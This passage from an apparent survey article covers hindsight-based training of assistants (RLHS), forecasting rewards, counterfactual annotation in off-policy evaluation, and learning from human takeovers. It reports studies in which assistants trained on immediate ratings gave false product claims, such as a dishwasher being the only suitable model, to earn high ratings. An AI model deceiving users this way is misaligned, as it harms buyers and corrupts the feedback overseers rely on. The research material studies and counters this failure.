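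Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer by having 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The model agreed with the majority on all ten pairs, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. With only ten pairs, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 20 attempts. Liang and colleagues also don't mention showing these people any outcomes, so the check may provide little evidence about judgements made in hindsight.

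### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator will make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these do not give the assistant a reason to deceive. The simulator never sees the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can change the simulated outcome of a given purchase. The assistant can, however, change a customer's beliefs as much as its persuasiveness allows.

This is correct, but a fixed error can still reward deception. In the shop with no 8K sets, suppose the simulator assigns a probability $q$ to the recommended set having 8K. The false claim leads to a purchase with an average simulated score of $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, while the honest answer scores 0, so the false claim scores higher when $q$ is above one half. RLHS therefore removes the reward for misleading people about things the simulator gets right, but can leave it in place where the simulator makes the same error as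 the false claim. It may also be difficult to keep the conversation away from the simulator in other settings, such as tutoring, where the tutor's explanation affects whether the student passes.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, to generate the outcomes. The table shows results for that assistant. Ratings and true utility (the score from the television example) both run from −1 to 1.

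| Training | Algorithm | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate feedback | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own model as simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The results were only slightly worse with the weaker simulator. This is encouraging, but whether a television has 8K is a simple fact that most of the scenarios specify. A simulator of medical or financial advice could go wrong in far more ways, and its errors might well resemble the assistant's.

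The paper's appendix also contains a theorem, which concerns how far ahead the evaluator sees. It assumes that all rewards lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, that $\gamma$ is below 1, and that the evaluator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with reliability $\beta$. The evaluator compares two histories that start from the same information and include $N$ steps of hindsight. If the true difference in return is $\Delta R$, the probability of preferring the first history lies between the two values of

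$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fraction is the most that events after step $N$ could change the difference. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The 10-step value is too large to guarantee anything useful. If the true difference is 2 and $\beta = 1$, the probability after 50 steps is between 87% and 89%, compared with 88% under perfect hindsight.

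Long enough hindsight is therefore nearly as good as unlimited hindsight for an evaluator who judges only by returns. The theorem does not cover simulator errors, hindsight bias or outcome bias. The two biases are the main reasons to doubt that real people judge only by returns.

### Results in simulation

A customer who never bought anything would score 0, so the assistants trained on immediate feedback left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The one trained with PPO had an average rating equivalent to 4.9 stars out of 5 and a utility of −0.71. DPO did less harm, perhaps because it learns from a fixed set of conversations, whereas PPO keeps producing new answers and reinforcing those the reward model scores highly. The gain from hindsight is large by comparison, though 0.18 is still a modest score.

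In these experiments, customers usually learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. When customers instead received all the information about the outcome, called oracle hindsight, their ratings aligned with utility. With partial hindsight, an assistant could still mislead customers about the products they didn't buy, and one did. A customer who could not see prices wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, and it was not specified whether a third did. The assistant said the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it.

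The customer would have been satisfied after delivery, because the racks were adjustable. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, on Liang and colleagues' measure, much higher than a machine without the feature would score. They describe the assistant's behaviour as withholding information, but the assistant also made a false statement, which the customer could not have discovered with partial hindsight.

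In the final version of the paper, published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that RLHS also did substantially better than RLHF at recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. These settings have the same structure as the shop. Each option has eight features, such as the freshness of the fish or the instructor's background, and each feature may be good, bad or unspecified. The results therefore show that the method isn't limited to electronics, but not that it works when quality is hard to define.

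The effects also carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, training on immediate feedback lowered accuracy and training with hindsight raised it. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up content. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on its question-answering part was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after RLHS. On its dialogue part, the figures were 58%, 57% and 62%. Most of RLHS's advantage over immediate feedback in question answering therefore came from avoiding a loss of accuracy. On a test from the TrustLLM benchmark of whether particular uses of personal information are acceptable, the correlation with the expected answers fell from 0.615 to 0.603 with immediate feedback and rose to 0.664 with RLHS.

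### What happened when people used the assistants

Liang and colleagues drew ten scenarios at random from their test set and had 20 people take part in each. These 200 people rated a shopping chatbot before and after the outcome. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight. After the second rating, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate is based on that choice.

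| Assistant | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost the same, although the RLHF assistant gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the RLHS assistant in none. A designer who saw only these immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS assistant but not for the RLHF one. Immediate ratings may therefore be reasonably informative about an honest assistant but stop being so once training has optimised for them. This is known as Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value when it becomes a target.

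People who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating, so they had little reason to change it. This makes both assistants' average ratings look more stable than they would if everyone had seen an outcome. Anyone an assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Discouraging purchases can't be the main reason the RLHS assistant succeeded, because an assistant that put everyone off buying would have a utility of 0, not 0.43. But if designers train on real customers' hindsight, they could fail to penalize an assistant for being too cautious.

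The study is also small because the assistants' answers were written in advance, so the ten people in each group of a scenario chose from the same prepared answers. The very low p-values (about 4 in 100 million for utility) were calculated as if people were independent, and they are stronger evidence about these conversations than about the assistants in general. The purchases were imaginary, and the researchers told participants what to want. However, Liang and colleagues found that the RLHS assistant did better in most of the individual scenarios. The same group ran the original experiments and the follow-up, so an independent replication would be valuable.

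### Luck in the outcome

RLHS replaces a customer's guess with a result, which depends partly on luck. A simulator could reduce the effect of luck by running the same purchase a thousand times and averaging the scores, as with the thousand bypass patients. However, RLHS as tested learns from comparisons that show which advice turned out better but not by how much.

Suppose a buyer values a cheap television at 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and an expensive one that certainly has 8K at 0.7. If the cheap television has an 80% chance of having 8K, its expected value is 0.6, so the AI assistant should recommend the expensive one. An evaluator who sees one simulated outcome and never makes a mistake will prefer the cheap recommendation 80% of the time, and the assistant will learn to give it. More simulated outcomes would only make the estimate of that 80% more precise. Oddly, an evaluator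 who makes mistakes as often as the standard formula predicts would choose the cheap recommendation 49% of the time, which slightly favours the correct recommendation.

A designer could show the evaluator many outcomes at once, such as "eight of these ten buyers got 8K", and ask which advice was better. The shopping experiments don't show how much this matters, because their outcomes mostly depended on facts the assistant already had.

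### Scoring forecasts against events

Another approach is to score what a model predicted instead of what it advised. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast news events. The model reads only material from before a cutoff date and gives a probability $p$ that something will happen. A second model, the resolver, reads later reports and decides whether it did ($y=1$) or didn't ($y=0$). The reward is

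$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Luck still affects every reward, but gambling no longer raises the average reward. If a television has a 20% chance of being 8K, a model that gives a probability of 20% receives an average reward of −0.50. The average is −0.69 if it gives 50% and −0.93 if it gives 1%. Scoring rules are called strictly proper if the honest probability always has the highest average reward.

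The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions. The model produced four forecasts for each question, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reinforced the ones that scored above the average of the four. The test questions were about later events and included 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 that a program had generated from news. In the table, the Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. For the log score, higher is better. The last row shows the scores for always answering 50%.

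| Forecaster | Metaculus, Brier | Metaculus, log | Generated, Brier | Generated, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | −0.721 | 0.243 | −0.717 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | −0.700 | 0.248 | −0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | −0.574 | 0.198 | −0.598 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | −0.683 | 0.226 | −0.714 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.250 | −0.693 |

The untrained model's log score was worse than it would have been if the model had always answered 50%, because it was often confidently wrong. Training reduced its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on Metaculus from 0.22 to 0.10. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from reduced overconfidence rather than better knowledge of the world. The improvement was still enough for the model to beat one seven times larger.

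Turtel and colleagues make the same argument about their resolver as Liang and colleagues do about their simulator. The resolver makes mistakes, which add noise, but the forecaster can't manipulate it because it doesn't see the forecasts. Its advantage over the simulator is that it reads about what really happened, but if it consistently misread the news in the same way, the forecaster would still learn something false.

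A proper scoring rule isn't enough if the training algorithm distorts it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that rules with the same best answer can still produce different learning signals from limited samples. *AlphaBet* (2026), which uses each event to score forecasts from several earlier dates, identifies a problem with the common version of GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of two forecasts, this division always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. If the true probability is 20%, a forecast of 1% beats a forecast of 20% four times out of five, so the model learns to say 1%. Comparisons of purchases have the same problem. Turtel and colleagues avoid it by subtracting the average reward without dividing.

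Event forecasts contain no human judgement, so they can teach an assistant what will happen but not what people want. Customers' later behaviour could show some of what they want. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests returned items and cancelled bookings as delayed signals. An assistant could, for example, forecast whether a buyer will return a television. It would need a separate reward for good recommendations, because an accurate forecast scores well even when it predicts that the customer will be unhappy with the purchase.

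### Learning from surprise

Two attempts with the same outcome normally get the same reward, even if the agent expected one to succeed and the other to fail. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changes this by recording the agent's expectation. After acting, but before learning the result, the agent predicts whether its action will succeed. If the prediction is wrong, the surprise $\xi$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Training multiplies the usual loss by $1 + \alpha\xi$, so with the default $\alpha = 1$, unexpected failures and successes count double.

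The justification splits the uncertainty about an outcome $y$, given the situation $s$ and action $a$, using the information $c$ that only the evaluator has:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid s,a,c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a,c]\big)$$

The first term is the luck that would remain even with the extra information, and the second is what the agent didn't know. A resolution missing from a television's listing belongs to the second term, because anyone who inspects the set can find it out. A set that looks perfect but breaks after a month belongs mostly to the first.

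Zhang and colleagues tested the method on science questions and on tasks that require software tools, where a program checks the answers. The table compares the method with two alternatives, which give the extra weight to randomly chosen attempts or to all failures. "Overconfidence" is measured at the end of training, as the percentage of attempts that failed among those the agent expected to succeed.

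| Extra weight on | Science, accuracy | Science, overconfidence | Tools, accuracy | Tools, overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 34.2 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Random attempts | 65.4 | 33.3 | 58.2 | 36.3 |
| All failures | 65.1 | 25.0 | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| Surprises ($\alpha=1$) | 64.0 | 23.9 | 58.2 | 33.6 |

Weighting by surprise made the agents better at predicting when they would fail, but it improved accuracy no more than random weighting did. On the science questions, weighting all failures worked nearly as well, because most surprises there were failures. In longer conversations with a simulated user, the agents' main error was instead doubting actions that worked. Doubling the default weight there pushed the agent towards predicting failure almost every time.

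A surprise also can't be traced to one of the two terms from its size alone. Suppose good advice works 80% of the time and the agent always expects it to work. Every failure is then a surprise, and with $\alpha = 1$ failures make up a third of the total weight instead of a fifth. The method could therefore make the luck problem worse where outcomes depend on luck, though this would mostly go unnoticed on tasks with checkable answers.

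The human study of RLHS recorded a similar gap between ratings given before and after the outcome was known, but did not use it for training. A designer who collected both ratings could look for false promises in the conversations with large drops, though some drops would only be due to bad luck.

Feedback given in hindsight can also be more detailed than a single number. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model first predicts in words what might go wrong with a task. Training then moves this prediction towards the words that a copy of the model finds likely after seeing the finished attempt and the correct answer. This helps when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards. With a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98% of groups. Ordinary training ended with a success rate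 of 0%, and adding the predictions raised it to 60.6%. The gains were usually smaller with larger models. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, average accuracy in mathematics rose from 46% to 56%.

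## Asking what would have happened, or what should have been done

After delivery, the television buyer knows how the recommended set turned out, and RLHS can simulate that outcome in advance. Neither the real outcome nor the simulated one shows what would have happened after a different choice. People can offer a prediction about that ("The other set would have suited me") or a correction ("You should have told me about the other set"). Designers mostly use predictions to estimate how well a new policy would do, and corrections to train the policy itself.

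### Estimating a policy from old records

Suppose an algorithm proposes new drug doses for a hospital's patients. Testing these doses on patients could be dangerous, so researchers want to estimate the results from the records of past patients. They call this off-policy evaluation. The policy the doctors followed when they treated those past patients is the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, and the algorithm's policy is the evaluation policy $\pi_e$.

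Importance sampling, a standard method, counts each patient according to how much more often the new policy would have chosen the treatment that the patient received:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Suppose doctors gave 20% of similar patients a high dose and the rest a low dose, and a new policy would give 80% the high dose. The estimate for the new policy weights each high-dose patient by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each low-dose patient by 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If 90% recover on the high dose and 50% on the low dose, the doctors' recovery rate is 58%, and the estimated rate for the new policy is 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.82, or 82%. This estimate is correct as long as the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the results.

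The method is unreliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. If one patient in a hundred received a drug that the new policy always prescribes, each of those patients counts a hundred times, and a few lucky recoveries can change the estimate. If nobody received it, the records contain no information about it. Longer treatments make this worse because the ratios for each decision are multiplied together, so five decisions with a ratio of 4 each give a patient a weight of 1,024.

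### Adding experts' predictions

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes filling the gaps by asking clinicians how a patient in the records would have done on another treatment. Each answer is a counterfactual annotation, a predicted reward $g$ for an action nobody took.

Adding each annotation to the records as if it were another patient gives wrong answers even when the annotations are right. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. The first kind always recovers (reward 1) and the second never does (reward 0), whether they get treatment A or B, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind, both on treatment A. An expert correctly adds that the first patient would also have recovered on B.

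Suppose the policy being evaluated gives B to the first kind of patient and A to the second. If the annotation is counted as a third patient, A and B each appear in half of the records for the first kind. The new policy never gives A to that kind, so the record with A gets a weight of 0 and the record with B gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The patient of the second kind has a weight of 1 and a reward of 0. The weighted rewards are therefore 0, 2 and 0, and their average is 2/3 instead of 0.5.

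The error arises because the patient who recovers now appears twice, which makes recovery look more common than it is.

Tang and Wiens instead split each patient's weight between what happened and what the expert predicted. If a patient received action $a$ and experts annotated other actions $\tilde a$, the patient contributes

$$w^a \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)}\, r + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} w^{\tilde a} \frac{\pi_e(\tilde a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a \mid s)}\, g^{\tilde a}$$

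The weights $w$ add up to 1 for each patient, and $\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)$ is the average weight that action $a$ receives in state $s$. With weights of one half, the first patient contributes 0.5 × (0/0.5) × 1 + 0.5 × (1/0.5) × 1 = 1 and the second contributes 0. The average is 0.5, which is correct.

If experts annotate every alternative and all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to $\pi_e(a \mid s)\,r + \sum \pi_e(\tilde a \mid s)\,g^{\tilde a}$, which averages the results of all the treatments according to how often the new policy would choose each one.

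The estimate is right on average if the annotations are right on average. If they are consistently too high or too low for some treatment, equal weighting leaves a fraction $1 - \pi_b(a \mid s)$ of that error in the estimate. For a policy that always gives that treatment, a fifth of the error remains if doctors gave it to 80% of such patients, and all of it remains if they never did.

When treatment involves several decisions, the annotation has to cover everything that follows. Ideally, clinicians would predict how the patient would do if the new policy made all the later decisions, but they will probably find it easier to imagine normal care continuing. Tang and Wiens tested both versions on 50 sets of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. In the table, "ranking" is the correlation between the estimated and true order of the policies, and the last column gives the percentage of policies correctly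 identified as better or worse than the one that produced the data.

| Method | Typical error | Ranking | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Split weights, later decisions by the new policy | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Split weights, normal care continues | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same, with a correction estimated from the data | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

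Adding perfect annotations in the wrong way was worse than having none. When the weights were split, random noise did little harm, even with a standard deviation of 1 on rewards between −1 and 1. Missing annotations did more harm, because all the weight for a patient without them must go to the recorded treatment, and such uneven weights can make the estimate less stable. Filling the gaps with a model fitted to the available annotations helped. All the annotations came from the simulator, so the experiment shows how much good predictions would help, but not whether clinicians can make them.

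### When the predictions are wrong

Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, looked for a way to use annotations that tolerates consistent errors. They started from the doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with a reward model $\hat R$, here a formula fitted to the data that predicts the result of each treatment:

$$\hat v = \operatorname{mean}_i\,\hat R(s_i,\pi_e) \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_i\,\rho_i\,\big(r_i - \hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

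Here $\rho_i$ is patient $i$'s importance-sampling weight, and both means are over all patients. The first term is the predicted result of the new policy. The second corrects that prediction using the differences between patients' predicted results and the results the hospital recorded. Annotations can help fit the reward model, compute the correction, or both.

Using the annotations only to fit the reward model works best. Suppose experts believe that 90% of patients would recover on treatment B, but the true figure is 50%. Doctors gave B to 20% of patients, and the new policy gives it to everyone. If the reward model matches the experts' belief, it predicts 0.9. The correction gives patients who received B a weight of five, and their outcomes average 0.4 below the prediction, so the correction is 0.2 × 5 × (−0.4) = −0.4. Adding this to 0.9 gives the correct estimate of 0.5. When annotations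 also enter the correction, it partly compares the experts' predictions with themselves, so some of the error remains.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the first version is unbiased no matter how wrong the annotations are. The proof assumes that the designer knows the probabilities in $\pi_b$ and $\pi_e$, and that doctors sometimes gave each treatment that the new policy would choose. The second assumption is a serious limitation, because annotations would be most valuable for untried treatments, and the estimate for those depends entirely on the annotator's accuracy. If no patient had received B, for example, nothing could have corrected the 0.9.

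Experts are also expensive, so the researchers in the same paper used a language model, OpenAI's o1, as the annotator. The data came from American hospital patients given potassium through a drip. The model predicted each patient's potassium level after a different dose, and the researchers used 100 of these predictions to evaluate how doctors dose patients with kidney disease, based on records of patients without it. Using the annotations only to fit the reward model gave the lowest error of all the methods. Tang and Wiens's estimator gave the highest, which suggests that the predictions were noticeably inaccurate.

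*APRIL*, a follow-up by Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), compared five language models on potassium and sodium treatment. Annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium when the old and new policies used very different doses, but helped little when the policies were nearly the same. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, and averaging two models' answers did no better than using the better model alone. The researchers checked the models' accuracy on doses that patients had received, since only those have known results. Good accuracy on these doses is encouraging, but doctors choose doses for a reason, and a model could be worse at predicting the effects of doses they decided against.

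More annotations can even do harm. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when the first annotation of a treatment is worth adding to the reward model. Ignoring interactions between treatments, it doesn't increase the error if

$$\varepsilon^2 \le (1-\pi_b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the annotator's consistent error, $n$ is the number of real results for that treatment, $\sigma^2$ is how much real results vary, and $\Delta$ is how much more the annotations vary.

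Suppose half of patients recover on a treatment ($\sigma^2 = 0.25$), doctors gave it to 10% of patients, and the hospital has ten results for it. An annotator thinks that 80% recover, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, and their answers vary as much as real results do. The first annotation passes the test because $\varepsilon^2 = 0.09$ is below $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. By the same analysis, up to three annotations from this person improve the estimate, but a fourth makes it worse than having none, because the consistent error then outweighs the reduction in noise. Compared with using no annotations, Xiang and colleagues' method for choosing what to annotate and whom to ask reduced squared error by 21% in a simulated clinic and by 11% in an education task with a language model as annotator.

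### What clinicians predicted

The largest test with real clinicians comes from intensive care. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied patients who remained unconscious after doctors restarted their hearts. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or after their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. Nobody knows how many would have recovered with full treatment. A model trained to count all these deaths as proof that recovery was impossible will learn the doctors' pessimism, and may encourage doctors to give up on similar patients.

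The researchers asked 38 international experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. Three or four experts at a time reviewed a case by video and then answered separately. In 36% of cases they all put the chance below 1%, and in 16% they all put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 48%, some put it below 1% and others put it at 1% or more. In 19% of cases, the estimates differed by at least three steps on a seven-step scale, such as no chance and a 5 to 10% chance. The experts were typically very confident even when they disagreed.

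The experts also knew that the patients had died, so hindsight bias may have lowered their estimates. To check calibration, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and hid those outcomes from the experts. This can reveal experts who are too pessimistic in general, although patients who recovered may differ from those for whom treatment stopped. The experts spent 1,032 hours on the reviews, or about 14 minutes per estimate.

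Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to train models that predict recovery. Their loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{known}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U}\big(f(x_j) - \tilde p_j\big)^2$$

The first part compares predictions with outcomes for the 1,068 patients whose outcomes were clear. The second pulls the prediction $f(x_j)$ for each of the other 1,429 patients, the set $U$, towards the experts' average estimate $\tilde p_j$. The models in the table differ in $\lambda$ and in how much extra weight $\mathcal{L}_{\text{known}}$ gives to patients with bad outcomes.

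| $\lambda$ | Weight on bad outcomes | Ranking of known cases | Brier score, known cases | Average distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The ranking column gives the chance that a model rates a random patient who recovered above a random patient who didn't. It hardly changes, so the models look equally good by ranking alone. But the model closest to the experts has a Brier score of 0.407 on known cases, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. It apparently gave very low chances of recovery to many people who recovered. If the experts are right about the uncertain patients, which no data can settle, the model trained only on known outcomes has the opposite problem, because its predictions for those patients are off by about 40 percentage points.

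Clinicians seem to agree more when the question is simpler. In *Physiology as Topology* (2026), three clinicians judged which way a patient's condition would change, and when, if one factor were different. They reached a consensus on 61 of 78 cases, and in 58 of those they chose the same direction as the researchers. A designer may get more reliable labels by asking which treatment would have been better than by asking for a probability.

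### Correcting the agent's own situations

When an expert says what an agent should have done, the agent can learn to copy that action. How well this works depends on which situations the expert's answers cover. Good drivers seldom drift off the road, so a car trained on recordings of them has few examples of drifting to learn from. One small mistake then takes it into a situation it hasn't learned to handle, where it makes bigger mistakes. In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the length of the journey.

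Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which repeats four steps:

1. The current policy drives, and the program records the states it visits.
2. An expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier ones.
4. It trains a new policy on the whole collection, for example by minimising $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{expert}} \mid s)$.

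The expert now corrects the mistakes the agent actually makes. The theory behind the method uses regret in the formal sense of Orabona's guessing game, measured here against the best single policy for all rounds. If the training algorithm's average regret over the rounds approaches zero, at least one of the policies it produces does well in the states that policy itself visits.

Corrections of this kind don't distinguish small errors from serious ones. A car that steers slightly wide and one that steers into a wall both get the label "turn left". The label can also mark a good action as wrong. If the expert would pass a tree on the left and the agent passes it safely on the right, the agent gets a correction it didn't need. If different experts choose different sides, a policy trained to minimise its average steering error may steer between them, towards the tree.

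Labelling every state is also tedious, and it's hard to judge from a recording how far to turn a wheel. It is easier for a person to watch the agent and take over when something goes wrong.

### What a takeover implies

The timing of a takeover provides information beyond the demonstration that follows. If a safety driver lets a car continue for ten minutes and then grabs the wheel, we can infer that the last moments were unacceptable and that the driving before them was tolerable. Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turned these inferences into constraints on the agent's value function, where $C(s,a)$ is the future cost that the agent predicts for an action and $B$ is the highest cost that the person will tolerate.

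| What the person does | Constraint | Penalty if the prediction violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent continue | $C(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\ C(s,a) - B)$ |
| Takes over just afterwards | $C(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\ B - C(s,a))$ |
| Chooses $a^*$ while in control | $C(s,a^*) \le C(s,a')$ for every other $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\ C(s,a^*) - C(s,a'))$ |

With $B = 10$, a predicted cost of 12 for an action the person accepted gives a penalty of 2, and a predicted cost of 7 for an action just before a takeover gives a penalty of 3. Training reduces the total penalty, and the agent then chooses actions with low predicted costs. In tests with a simulated and a real vehicle, the agent learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human control. The method needs so little human control because it also learns from the long stretches in which the person does nothing.

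Other methods need fewer assumptions about the person's skill. *RLIF* (Luo et al., 2024) treats the takeover itself as a negative reward and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent to avoid it. The agent doesn't have to copy what the person did next, so it can learn to drive better than a person who notices danger well but drives clumsily.

A takeover can also be read as a preference for the person's own action over the agent's in the same state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends that preference to the states the agent would have reached if it had carried on, assuming the person would have made the same correction there. This reduced the human demonstration needed in simulated driving and robot tasks. Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous states, but the same correction is less likely to still be right.

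All of these methods depend on timing. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and the person takes a second and a half to react. The mistake happened about fifteen actions before the takeover, so if the designer treats only the last five actions as unacceptable, the mistake is labelled "tolerable". The method would also count everything the car does while the person is looking at a phone as approved, and it would label good driving unacceptable when a nervous person takes over unnecessarily. Recording where the person was looking might help, as might asking after each takeover what prompted it.

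### Nobody sees the other path

Predictions and corrections both concern something that didn't happen, so errors in them are seldom discovered. Even unlimited data would not always help. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A perfect experiment would show 50% recovery in both groups either way, so we couldn't use it to determine whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug. In the first case they certainly would have, and in the second they certainly would not.

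Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the same ambiguity arises with more than two outcomes. An analyst has to add an assumption that they cannot test with data, such as that the drug never harms anyone.

The problem is less serious for estimating a policy's value, which requires only the average result of each treatment, so annotators can be wrong about individual patients as long as their errors cancel out. It is more serious when a training signal depends on whether one particular decision caused a patient's death. Oberst and Sontag suggest using computed counterfactuals to find the patients whose outcomes would supposedly have changed most under a new policy, so that doctors can review them. In their simulated example, this exposed dangerous assumptions in a policy that standard evaluation had rated too highly.

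Agreement between annotators is a weak test of whether their judgements are correct, since they may share a bias. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) notes that there is still no widely accepted way to evaluate predictions about treatments that patients did not receive. Corrections are easier to test. For example, a driver's correction can be tried the next time the car reaches a similar bend.

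### Corrections that an agent can try out

A computer can sometimes return to an earlier decision and try a different action. *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model correct its own attempts at tasks such as online shopping and box-pushing puzzles. The model reviews an attempt, labels one step $\tau$ as the mistake, and writes a short lesson $e$. The program then restarts the task and replays the earlier actions up to that step. Given the lesson, the model chooses a new action $a'_\tau$ and continues from there.

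Training then removes the lesson and teaches the model to choose the new action from the original history $h_\tau$ and task $q$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a'_\tau \mid h_\tau, q)]$$

A second term trains the model on successful attempts so it doesn't forget what it could already do. The table compares models before and after this training. All had already learned from final results with GRPO. The first four rows are for a model with 7 billion parameters and the last is for one with 72 billion.

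| Task | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Best of 128, before | Best of 128, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Sokoban (puzzles) | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20.5% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 47.9% |

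The corrections mostly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts, but its success rate on a single attempt fell in three of the five tasks. Results were better when Ge and colleagues alternated self-correction with more GRPO training. The single-attempt success rate then reached 78.7% in Sokoban, compared with 70.7% for extra GRPO training alone, and 74.3% in WebShop, compared with 71.2%. In this version, the model also learned from its own reflections when they had led to success.

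Such an agent can produce corrections far more cheaply than the cardiac experts and can test whether they work. But it needs a task that the program can restart exactly and that gives informative feedback. A shopping simulator meets both conditions, but a hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state, and a real shop can't return a buyer to the checkout with no memory of the first television.

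## Using the reasons people give

An agent learns from a correction what it should have done in one situation. If the person also gives a reason, the agent can learn where else the correction applies, because the reason identifies the feature of the decision that mattered.

### What one reason adds to one choice

Suppose a buyer picks a television with 8K resolution and a thin frame over one with neither. A television scores $\theta_1$ for having 8K resolution and $\theta_2$ for having a thin frame, and the designer considers three pairs of these weights equally likely. The buyer then adds, "I chose it for the resolution."

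| Weights (8K, thin frame) | Chance of this choice | Chance of this reason | Probability after the choice | Probability after the choice and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% | 33% | 59% |
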